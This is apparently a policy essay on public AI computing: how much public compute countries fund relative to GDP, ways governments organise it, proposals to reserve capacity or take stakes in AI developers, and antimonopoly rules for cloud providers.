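Countries differ a good deal in how much they invest in public computing relative to GDP. For *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, Raffel (2026) searched the web for clusters that academics can generally apply to use and tabulated about 80, with help from the AI models Claude and Gemini. Raffel then added up the 16-bit speed of the GPUs in each country's clusters and plotted the total against GDP.

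Richer countries had more public compute. Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States were well above the main trend, and Raffel noticed that they seemed to follow a higher trend line. Some of them were there because of a single machine, such as LUMI in Finland or Alps in Switzerland. Canada was on the main line. Raffel estimated that it could join the leading group by spending a planned 980 million Canadian dollars on about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That would add 22.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, six times Nagar and Eaves's figure for NAIRR and a little over 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. South Korea has announced 50,000 GPUs for its public sector.

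Raffel warns that the list may be missing some clusters and that some of the numbers were hard to pin down. After finishing it, Raffel learned of Epoch AI's dataset and found that the two lists mostly overlapped, which suggests that Raffel's covers the larger machines well. Crediting each cluster to the country where it stands is a bigger problem, because EuroHPC shares LUMI and Italy's Leonardo with researchers across Europe. The American total overstates what an ordinary researcher could use because it includes El Capitan, which is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons.

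The comparison also leaves out private compute, so it measures a government's effort but not how its computing power compares with that of companies. The United States does well on Raffel's chart even though its companies own most of the world's AI chips.

### Four ways to organise public AI

Governments that spend the same amount can end up with very different degrees of control. Sitaraman and Parek, at Vanderbilt University, studied nine governments and found four approaches.

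In outsourced provision, the government buys computing or models from private companies. This is quick, but it can strengthen companies that already dominate the market and leave officials without the knowledge to judge what they are buying. In networked collaboration, the government funds universities and research institutes and lets them make most technical decisions. This supports research that no company would pay for, but it would need huge and lasting budgets to rival industry. In state-corporate fusion, the government acts through state-owned enterprises and investment funds, and China is the main example. In a public option, the government creates and runs its own service alongside private ones, as public libraries operate alongside bookshops.

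Sitaraman and Parek class Empire AI as networked collaboration and NAIRR as outsourced provision, because companies donated much of what the NAIRR pilot offered. Davies and Vipra instead class NAIRR, like Britain's programme, as direct provision by the state. Each description fits part of NAIRR. The H100s at university centres are public compute by any definition, while a credit for Microsoft's cloud gives a researcher time on a machine Microsoft owns. If every company withdrew, the programme would keep the university chips but lose access to the newest commercial models.

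Davies and Vipra drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts for their report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They found that most programmes mainly serve researchers rather than wider public needs, partly because public supercomputing developed around scientific research. They also warned that public money can entrench the companies that governments hope to depend on less. This risk is clearest with vouchers for commercial clouds, which India has used, because the money goes directly to existing suppliers. But a government that owns its cluster still has to buy the chips, usually from Nvidia.

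At today's scale, public purchases hardly matter to Nvidia. They would matter a great deal if American governments spent $137 billion a year, because those governments would become some of the chip industry's largest customers. A bigger public share of computing power would then weaken the companies that own data centres but enrich Nvidia, which supplies them. Davies and Vipra suggest keeping industry lobbyists away from public compute strategy, attaching conditions to the use of public machines and combining purchases with measures to increase competition.

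### Research tools or a check on power

None of the five programmes has the stated legal purpose of limiting AI companies' power. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) describes NAIRR as a way to broaden participation in AI and support American innovation. Europe aims to strengthen its science and industry, Britain to give its researchers first-class machines, and New York to support university research and regional growth. OpenAI and Anthropic are among NAIRR's donors, which would be surprising if the programme were meant to limit their power.

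CalCompute's supporters come closest to wanting such a check. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, promised that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market", which the group considers dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The UC CalCompute Coalition has argued that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why California needs its own machines. The statute has more modest aims, which are research that benefits the public and wider access to computing, and a California Assembly committee analysis mentions AI research and safety testing. CalCompute currently has no machines, but the law requires "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", so it would not depend on machines owned by others.

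A research programme can restrain companies indirectly by giving academics the computing time to test models and publish results that a developer would prefer to keep quiet. Such testing requires access to the model, but far fewer chips than competing with the developer would. Britain has gone somewhat further by promising its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority use of the national machines. The institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, so some of Britain's public compute directly supports oversight.

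It also matters who sets the rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how farmers and fishers manage shared water and fish stocks. She found that long-lasting arrangements usually let the people affected by the rules take part in changing them. The paper counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as shared pools of compute, but pooling a resource does not by itself give users a vote. NAIRR's new operations centre will have a forum to collect users' views. California's consortium would include three labour representatives and three from groups such as consumer advocates, but it dissolves once it delivers its report, before the cluster is built. Another problem is how to divide control of a public machine among branches of government, which matters more if the machine is powerful.

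### Staff, shutdowns and contractors

Lockwood doubts that governments could build strong AI systems of their own, even with generous funding. Lockwood is responding to *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, who want the US government to own and operate cloud infrastructure, data and models.

Lockwood's main objection is that the government would struggle to hire AI experts. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a sense of mission to attract experts for less than industry pays them, and they expect these experts to help the government judge private contractors too. Lockwood replies that no such cheap experts exist in AI. To compete, an agency might have to pay them more than the president earns, and it would still offer them slow decisions by consensus. The budget for NAIRR's operations centre, for example, averages $7 million a year, enough to pay 17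 people the president's salary of $400,000 if the centre spent money on nothing else. The objection is strong against a plan to match the frontier developers, where skilled labour matters at least as much as chips, but weaker against running an existing open model, which takes a good engineering team rather than hundreds of leading researchers.

Public machines may also stop running when legislators fail to pass a budget. Lockwood was working at a government laboratory when Congress failed to pass one, and kept getting paid only because a contractor was the employer. A private owner would not let a data centre full of GPUs sit idle for days. Legislators could prevent such shutdowns by funding operations several years ahead, as NSF plans to do for its San Diego centre. They would have to do so for any machine that courts or hospitals relied on.

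The two sides disagree most sharply over dependence on companies. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a contractor might withhold an important product because its leaders disagreed with government policy. Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done that, and thought the lasting damage to its business would deter a firm from trying. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is a later but only partial example, because the company restricted certain uses but did not stop selling.

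Lockwood's stronger argument is that the government already provides excellent scientific computers through partnerships with industry. The national laboratories depend heavily on contractors, and Lockwood sees no reason to replace them with civil servants. But a laboratory that works well while its suppliers cooperate may not be much of a safeguard in a conflict with them. It would still have the chips, which would keep working for years after a supplier withdrew.

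Public machines may also be unable to train a competitive model. Lockwood challenged the government to fully train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on one of its ten best supercomputers, not just run a few steps to produce a paper. Public machines have completed smaller projects. Garrido-Merchán cites BigScience, an international collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputer time, and Nagar and Eaves note that a Chinese state laboratory's supercomputers trained some of Huawei's Pangu models. Neither example shows that a government could keep up with the leading developers year after year.

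Other opponents fear that a government could build its rulers' preferences into an official model. Lockwood shares some of this suspicion and calls it absurd to think that anything government makes would be free of conflicts of interest. Sitaraman and Pascal concede that American agencies have spied on civil rights leaders and collected private data in bulk, but argue that officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. A government can lend computer time to universities without an official model, but if it wanted AI for its own police or courts, it would still have to choose a model and decide how it should behave.

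## Public claims on privately built capacity

A government that can't afford to build data centres on Amazon's scale might instead claim part of what companies build. It could require a set-aside, a fixed part of each data centre that the owner must reserve for public or non-profit use. It could take shares in the companies, which bring money and sometimes votes. It could also take over a company and control how it uses its compute. American politicians and writers proposed versions of all three ideas in 2026. Most spoke of giving the public a share of AI, but only some of the proposals would give the public any compute.

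### Reserving part of a data centre

In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) suggests that hyperscalers set aside "civic compute credits" when they build data centres. Non-profits, local governments and educational institutions could use the credits as they liked. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, compares the reservation to a public park. She was responding to an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg promised to spread advanced AI widely but left companies to decide how to divide the compute.

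Goodman cites two precedents. American cable companies had to provide channels for public, educational and government programmes when they built their networks, and the Federal Communications Commission reserved some broadcast channels for non-commercial stations. Cable is the closer match. A cable company needed a franchise from the local government to run its wires along public streets, and the government could ask for channels in return. The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 confirmed that power and generally barred the company from editing what the public channels showed. A reserved broadcast channel gave a station only the right to use a frequency, and the station still had to pay for a transmitter. The AI equivalent of a reserved broadcast channel would be a reserved plot of land or grid connection, and a public body would still have to buy its own chips.

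Goodman gives no percentage. At Colossus's ratio of 1,500 watts per chip, a one-gigawatt site holds about 667,000 H100s. If the law reserved 5% of that capacity for public use, the public would get about 33,000 chips.

| Measure | The public's 5% |
|---|---|
| Power | 50 megawatts |
| Cost of the hardware, at $35,000 per chip | $1.2 billion |
| One year's rent, at an assumed $3 per chip per hour | $880 million |
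| Copies of a model that needs 30 chips | 1,100 |
| Time to do 10²⁶ operations, at 40% of peak speed | About three months |

This one reservation would be more than six times the size of NAIRR. But a 5% rule could never give the public more than 5% of the country's compute. If the rule exempts existing sites and the total stock triples each year, the public could use 3.3% of the total after one year and 4.8% after three. The reservation would have to be 17% to reach even the lower spending benchmark.

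A public claim on five per cent of capacity would cost the treasury almost nothing. Companies would pay for it and try to recover the money from their customers or from the towns that want their data centres. Five per cent of the $670 billion that companies planned to invest in 2026 is about $34 billion, but the real cost would be somewhat lower because not all of that money goes into data centres.

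### Allocation, resale and old chips

Goodman lists who could use the credits but doesn't say who would divide them up. If the company divided them, it could reward friendly universities and leave out its critics. The county that approves the site has a good claim, but a rural county could hardly use 33,000 chips. A state agency or a national programme could spread the computing time more widely, though people living near the data centre would get less of the benefit.

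A small charity might prefer cash to chip-hours. If it can sell its credits, the processing time goes back to commercial users, perhaps even to the company that built the site. Many schools and colleges did something similar with a band of spectrum near 2.5 gigahertz that the FCC had reserved for education, leasing most of their capacity to wireless companies. A ban on resale would prevent this but leave chips idle whenever public users had no work for them. One compromise is to let public bodies trade credits among themselves and to require the company to pay for any hours left over.

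A badly written rule would let companies meet their quota with their oldest hardware. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so 33,000 A100s would supply only 11,000 H100-equivalents, and the public's 5% would be about 1.7%. Credits in dollars buy less computing time when chip rents rise, 23% less after a 30% increase like that of 2026.

It would be safer to reserve 5% of the time on every chip at the site. Public users could use their share in one block, which would give them all 667,000 chips for 18 days a year. In principle they could finish the three-month training run in under five days, although the company would have to interrupt its own work. Officials would need to know what is in the building to enforce any of these rules. Goodman proposes that companies disclose how much compute they control, who gets it, including themselves, and on what terms.

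Local governments have some bargaining power because companies need permission to build. Brookings describes a contract that officials in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated with Chirisa Technology Parks, whose planned data centre had a $6 billion commitment from CoreWeave. After several months of talks, the developer accepted strict noise limits, reliance on clean energy and a cap of 20,000 gallons of water a day. A city could ask for compute too, but a developer that refused might win in court. The US Supreme Court requires conditions on building permits to relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them, and a university's shortage of chips, unlike noise, is not an effect of a data centre. A state would have a stronger legal position if it asked for compute in return for a subsidy or a tax break, because the company is free to decline the offer.

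The chips would stay in the company's building under any of these arrangements, so the company could still cut off the public's access and argue about the contract afterwards.

### The stakes proposed in 2026

The US government took shares in technology companies before it considered taking them in AI developers. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip manufacturing. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported the following July that Intel's shares had since risen by nearly 400%, during a general boom in chip stocks.

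On 5 June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were considering government stakes in AI companies, saying, "Pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a fund would pass the returns on to the public. No legal mechanism for this existed, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

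Two weeks later the White House still hadn't said how large a stake it wanted, according to Fortune (2026). The commerce secretary reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The treasury secretary preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a government scheme of investment accounts for children.

In early July, the Financial Times reported that the stake OpenAI had offered the US government was 5%. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based the dollar figure on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Divided among about 340 million Americans, the stake would be worth about $125 per person. A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI hoped that other developers would give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google,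 Meta and Anthropic had not said they would.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the government. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party. The commission would also choose representatives for each company's board, who would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when this reduced profits.

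*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, proposes an annual payout of 5% of the fund's value, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. The fund would struggle to raise this cash at first, because fast-growing companies seldom pay large dividends. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) forecasts that Anthropic will burn billions of dollars in its first years as a listed company. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to make the payments, a 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and the fund would lose the votes attached to the shares it sold. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

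Since then, companies have made offers on their own terms. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give money to charities or directly to groups of people, but Anthropic would own it outright. Three days later, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. According to Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin's *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (2026), Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give the shares to the public and pledged SpaceX stock to every American child.

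### Why 5% of the shares is not 5% of the chips

A share entitles its holder to part of any profit the company distributes, and usually to a vote, but not to use of the company's property. If a developer with a million chips moves 200,000 of them from serving customers to a secret project, a government with 5% of the shares and no votes can't stop the move or use any of the chips, and it may never hear about the project. If the project makes money, the government gets 5% of any dividend.

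Ordinary shareholder votes may not help much either. Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that, according to the company's prospectus, seven people, including its chief executive, will hold 50.1% of the voting power through a special class of stock, so an investor who bought every other share would still lose a vote against them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their compute, so owning shares in them does not bring ownership of most of the chips they use. According to its summary, the senator's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover companies that run AI data centres or computing infrastructure too. Those with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations within 90 days. The commission would therefore hold half the votes in the companies that own the chips. It could block a decision, but would need other shareholders' support to pass one,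 such as reserving chips for hospitals.

A fund without voting rights could still use its money to rent compute. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) lists public compute among the things such a fund might pay for. If OpenAI's proposed stake yielded 5% a year, or $2.1 billion, that income would rent about 81,000 H100s year-round at $3 an hour each, more than twice the number reserved at the one-gigawatt site. But this requires OpenAI to pay dividends and chip owners to keep renting to outsiders.

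### The state as regulator and shareholder

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when strict regulation makes the company less valuable. Axios raised this problem about OpenAI's offer, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. If a delay cut the company's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. A 10% fall across the industry would cost the senator's fund $700 billion and reduce everyone's annual payment by about $100, which voters would notice.

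In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders develop the objection. They expect a fund with shares in Nvidia to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Their main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that this ownership has not made the companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy.

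They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect friendly policy to be worth more than the shares they give up. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% offer looked like a "political move". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, likewise suggests that the two companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. These are guesses about motives, but a company has an obvious reason to want its regulator as a part-owner.

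Norway is weaker evidence that owning shares makes a government depend on an industry, because it also taxes oil profits heavily and would depend on oil even if it owned no shares. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax AI, for example through the energy data centres use, but a government that relied on that tax would have a reason to want more data centres. The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a larger interest in a profitable company than a 5% stake would.

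Government shareholdings create one conflict of interest that a general tax does not. Under a tax, when OpenAI loses customers to Google, the treasury collects less from OpenAI and more from Google. A government with shares only in OpenAI loses money, so it has a reason to protect OpenAI from competitors. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the favouritism, but the developers would then share an owner that profits when they compete less. American Action Forum notes that US antitrust law bars anyone from being a director of two competing firms. The senator's bill prohibits the commission from coordinating the companies, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's representatives have the same goals.

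Kalash thinks a government can manage the conflict if it stays a passive shareholder. A fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI would hold the shares, and its voting rights would be capped or suspended. The companies would get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety rules, and no preference for public contracts. These limits would probably restrain the fund's managers and career regulators, but they would do less to restrain a president or a legislature, since both answer to voters who receive the payments.

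The senator's bill takes the opposite approach and orders the commissioners to promote public safety, fair competition and other goals besides financial solvency. A shareholder with those orders has less reason to be lenient with a company. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) also argue, in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". But the bill would give seven presidential nominees a say in every large AI business, and American Action Forum expects officials to use that for political ends. The two approaches are hard to combine, because the limits that keep politicians out of a company also prevent the public from directing its compute.

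### Turning developers into public agencies

In August, two months after criticising the senator's plan, Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a more drastic proposal, that the government turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors give up on them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the two companies may never make a lasting profit because their models are expensive to train, become outdated within months and compete with free models that are only slightly worse.

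The plan would split product development from compute operations. The researchers and engineers who make the models would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated charges. The people who design the models would not own the machines, and no single body would own all of them, which is an advantage the article doesn't spell out. Schneier and Nathan Sanders stress other benefits, such as models that are open to inspection and free of advertising, and an end to costly competition between training runs.

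So far, investors have not rejected either company. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and Anthropic filed to list its shares in October. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, so taking over OpenAI alone might cost about six times the $137 billion a year needed for a 17% share of new capacity. The price would be far lower after a crash, but the government would also take on a business that was losing money. Kalash warns against making the taxpayer the "buyer of last resort" after private investors have taken the earlier gains.

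There would also be fewer machines to take over than the plan implies. The new utilities would inherit OpenAI's and Anthropic's leases, but companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would still own the chips. Those companies might sell them cheaply in a crash, but that would be a second purchase. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* instead proposes public ownership of every data centre on federal land. The public would then possess the chips, though only at those sites.

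Keeping the staff would be difficult. The article proposes salaries in line with the civil service and accepts that some employees would leave. Google and Meta would still be private and could hire them. Because methods are improving so fast, an agency that lost its best researchers could fall well behind within a year or two, even if it kept all its compute. Schneier and Nathan Sanders might not mind, since they want useful public services more than a race to AGI. Schneier on Security praises Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on existing supercomputers, for its transparency and respect for copyright, but concedes that it doesn't seriously compete with the leading models on performance.

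Nationalisation would also put two of the five AI developers that use the most compute under one government. The two could no longer check each other as independent rivals, and the remaining private developers would compete with the government that writes their regulations.

### Cost, speed, law and power

| | 5% set-aside | 5% non-voting stake | 50% voting stake | Nationalising a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
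| What the public receives | Processing time | Money | Money and votes | Control of the models and of rented compute |
| Cost to the treasury | Administration | None if donated | No purchase price, but a risk of paying compensation | The purchase price and any later losses |
| Speed | As new sites open | Soon after Congress agrees | 90 days after enactment, before lawsuits | Quick in a collapse, otherwise slow |
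| Legal obstacles | Limits on permit conditions | Probably needs a new law | New law; likely challenge as a taking of property | New law; compensation |
| Effect on power | More people can use compute, but companies keep the chips | Almost none | A commission can block company decisions | Control moves to the government |

A set-aside is the only cheap option that gives the public any computing. A country that fears losing access to AI would therefore find it more useful than a small stake, even if the stake is worth more money. The stake is better for a country that mainly fears losing tax revenue. Neither would stop an executive from misusing the other 95% of a company's chips. The senator's voting stake might prevent such misuse if the government's directors found out in time, but this protection depends on who appoints the commission.

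Governments can also bargain for narrower rights when companies want something from them. India has given developers computing time and may reportedly take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Kalash suggests that governments ask for warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) and guaranteed access to computing. A supplier would also have to keep essential public services running and leave safety documents or key parts of its system with a third party. If a company failed or stopped selling to a hospital that depended on its AI, those last two terms would help the hospital more than any dividend.

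## Rules that make private owners open their capacity

A government can bargain with companies one at a time for guaranteed access, or it can pass a law that requires every owner to treat outsiders fairly. Under such a law, owners keep their chips but lose some of their freedom to decide who uses them. Legislatures have imposed this duty on railways and telephone networks, whose customers often had no other supplier and sometimes competed with the owner.

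In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for applying such laws to AI. They favour rules that take effect before any harm, because an antitrust case can take years and corrects only one company's conduct at a time. They also reject the common worry that AI changes too fast to regulate, because they think the industry's basic structure is stable. Nvidia's position has weakened since they wrote, but a few large companies still own most of the chips. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) turned several of these ideas into a draft bill for the US Congress.

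### A shortage in one data centre

Access rules matter most when chips are scarce. The AI Now Institute's 2023 report on compute describes an early shortage in which Microsoft reportedly rationed its own hardware. OpenAI's chief executive told Congress that the company was so short of GPUs that it would rather fewer people used its product. Ramzanali cites a January 2025 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, which found that one cloud company had put a start-up behind a large AI partner in the queue for scarce chips.

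Suppose a company owns a data centre with 100,000 chips, trains its own model there and rents out the spare chips. In a shortage, its laboratory wants 60,000 chips, a rival developer wants 60,000, and small customers such as start-ups and hospitals together want 30,000. With no rule, the owner would probably supply its laboratory in full. It might then serve the small customers, who are no threat to it, and leave the rival with 10,000.

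| | Owner's laboratory | Rival developer | Small customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips wanted | 60,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| No rule | 60,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Equal treatment, everyone cut by a third | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Laboratory and data centre separated, chips to the highest bidders | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the two developers bid equally and outbid everyone else.

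### Serving everyone on equal terms

Common carriage is a legal duty to serve all customers on equal terms. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 imposed a version of it on American railways. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali compares today's cloud companies to railways that controlled 90% of coal transport until states and Congress regulated their prices.

The draft bill would forbid a cloud company from discriminating between "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. The company's own laboratory would count as a user. The bill would specifically ban favouring an affiliated business when supply is limited. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce it, and injured customers could sue for three times their losses. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to create such a duty. The Federal Communications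 Commission tried to impose a similar rule on broadband companies under a 1934 statute, but an appeals court rejected its legal basis in January 2025.

In the example, equal treatment would quadruple the rival's chips, but the small customers would lose a third of theirs. Customers who expected a proportional cut would also ask for more chips than they needed.

The owner could try to get round the rule by charging everyone a very high price. At $10 an hour each, 40,000 chips cost $3.5 billion a year. The rival would have to find that money, while the owner's laboratory would be paying its own parent company. In an earlier brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania note that regulators in some industries set prices directly and allow a reasonable return on investment, which Ramzanali's bill doesn't do.

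The owner can also provide equal numbers of chips but unequal service. It could scatter the rival's 40,000 chips among small clusters, making them nearly useless for a large training run. It could also offer the best terms only to customers who sign for ten years, and argue that nobody but its own laboratory is "similarly situated". The rival might win in court, but damages paid three years later would not restore its place in a fast-moving industry.

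The bill also bans the cloud credits that companies give to start-ups and researchers, because credits can tie new customers to one supplier. Read literally, the ban would stop companies from donating cloud time to NAIRR. A legislature that wanted both equal treatment and a reserved public share would have to write an exception.

An equal right to rent chips doesn't include a right to use anyone's model. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”* describes a separate proposal for neutral access to models. Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan proposed it because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with some of the start-ups they supply.

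### Separating clouds from AI developers

Structural separation bars a company from owning two particular lines of business. American law has kept railways out of coal mining and banks out of some other trades. Starting a year after it became law, Ramzanali's bill would bar cloud companies from owning or controlling any business that develops, sells or uses AI models, except to improve their own operations. Owning 25% of a business would count as control, and so would some smaller stakes. Cloud companies also could not share directors or staff with such businesses.

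This is easier to police than equal treatment. An inspector only has to establish who owns a business, whereas a discrimination case may depend on thousands of decisions about queues and network speeds. In the example, the data centre's new owners would have no reason to hold back the rival, but they would also have no reason to help small customers, whom the two developers could outbid for every chip.

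The bill exempts companies that use their own computers, which leaves a large gap. Before the deadline, the owner could assign 60,000 chips to its laboratory and put only the other 40,000 into the new cloud company. Google could do much the same, since it already keeps about half of its machine-learning compute for itself. The law would not cover Meta's in-house data centres.

Companies may also be able to avoid the bill's rules by leasing. The bill uses a standard definition of cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of resources. A company that leases a whole cluster to one tenant, as SpaceXAI did with Anthropic, could argue that it isn't selling cloud computing.

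### Switching suppliers and exclusive deals

Interoperability rules require different companies' systems to work together, so that customers can switch suppliers or use several at once. Cloud companies have made this difficult by charging "egress fees" to move data out, though they charge nothing to bring it in. Customers may also have to rewrite software and retrain staff to switch. The draft bill would abolish the fees. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would list the services that must work together, and those who enforce the rest of the bill could act against companies that refused to comply.

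Rules limiting what cloud companies charge customers to move their data out would help a small business more than a frontier developer. At an assumed five cents a gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes costs $50,000, the same as renting 40,000 chips for 25 minutes at $3 per chip per hour. In the example, the rival could afford the fee, but other data centres would be full too. A company could also get around the rule by raising a different charge. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft has raised the price of Office licences for customers who take their data out of its cloud.

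If a rival has promised to rent computing power from only one owner, a ban on such promises would let it look elsewhere. Antitrust authorities can already challenge exclusive contracts that harm competition, but they have to prove the harm. Ramzanali's bill would address exclusivity less directly, by banning discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. An owner could still commit all its spare capacity to one favoured customer by contract, which would have much the same effect without any promise of exclusivity.

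### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control lets an authority examine a takeover and try to stop it if it would reduce competition. In the example, the rival might run so short of chips that it agrees to sell itself to the owner. Blocking the sale would keep the two developers independent, but it wouldn't give the rival more chips.

Companies can gain influence over each other without a takeover. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google at least $2 billion in Anthropic. The FTC found that these partnerships had some features of acquisitions, including shares in the developers, exclusivity rights and information exchange.

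In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Merger rules are even harder to apply to a long lease, like the one between SpaceXAI and Anthropic, because a lease transfers no shares.

### Publishing prices and queues

A disclosure rule only stops companies from keeping their terms secret, but the other rules are hard to enforce without it. Large customers now negotiate private discounts, so a start-up can't easily tell whether a competitor pays less. Ramzanali's bill would require cloud companies to publish all their prices, along with their policies on refusing customers and on who gets priority.

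Owners would not have to publish how many chips they have or who is using them. The rival in the example could read the owner's policy on shortages without learning that the owner's laboratory had 60,000 chips, and it would learn very little from a policy such as "according to business need". Goodman's proposal, which covers capacity and its recipients, would be more useful here. Companies could give the most sensitive figures to a regulator in confidence.

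Public prices discourage price cuts in a market with three large sellers. Each can see at once when another cuts its price, so none gains much by going first. Secret discounts are unfair to small customers, but they are also one way large sellers compete.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Britain has investigated cloud companies more thoroughly than any other country. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, recommended considering whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to impose binding rules on them. The investigation found that both companies have significant market power, and that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some business software than it charged customers of its own cloud.

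In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open designation investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, as it set out in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The two companies volunteered to drop egress fees for British customers who switch providers, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. Microsoft had made no material progress on software licensing, so the CMA decided to investigate its business software instead.

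The inquiry's former chair called the cloud decision sensible and pragmatic, according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. An executive at Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, expected people to ask whether the regulator was using its new powers enough.

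By October the CMA thought that Amazon and Microsoft could do more for cloud customers (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It also proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. The investigation has made switching cloud providers cheaper, but the March changes don't determine who gets AI chips in a shortage.

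In 2025, the European Commission accepted commitments from Microsoft over tying Teams, its video-meeting program, to its other software. That November, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat their customers and competitors. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching cloud provider.

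American authorities have mostly studied AI partnerships without changing them. The FTC's January 2025 report on them imposed no obligations. In March 2025 the Justice Department, which had won a case against Google's search monopoly, dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the best-known exclusive arrangement through bargaining. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, and that October it gave up its right of first refusal.

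### The case for integrated companies

Large data centres cost less per chip than small ones, and a company with its own laboratory has a reliable first customer for each new site. It can also design chips, networks and models to suit each other, as Google does. Breaking up such a company could raise costs, and a separate cloud company would add its own profit margin to the price of every chip.

But neither common carriage nor separation requires anyone to break up a cluster. All 100,000 chips in the example could stay in one building under either rule. If economies of scale leave a country with only a few large clusters, customers will have few alternatives, which is the usual reason for regulating a utility. Ramzanali adds that shareholders might gain from a separation, partly because some businesses hesitate to buy computing from a competitor.

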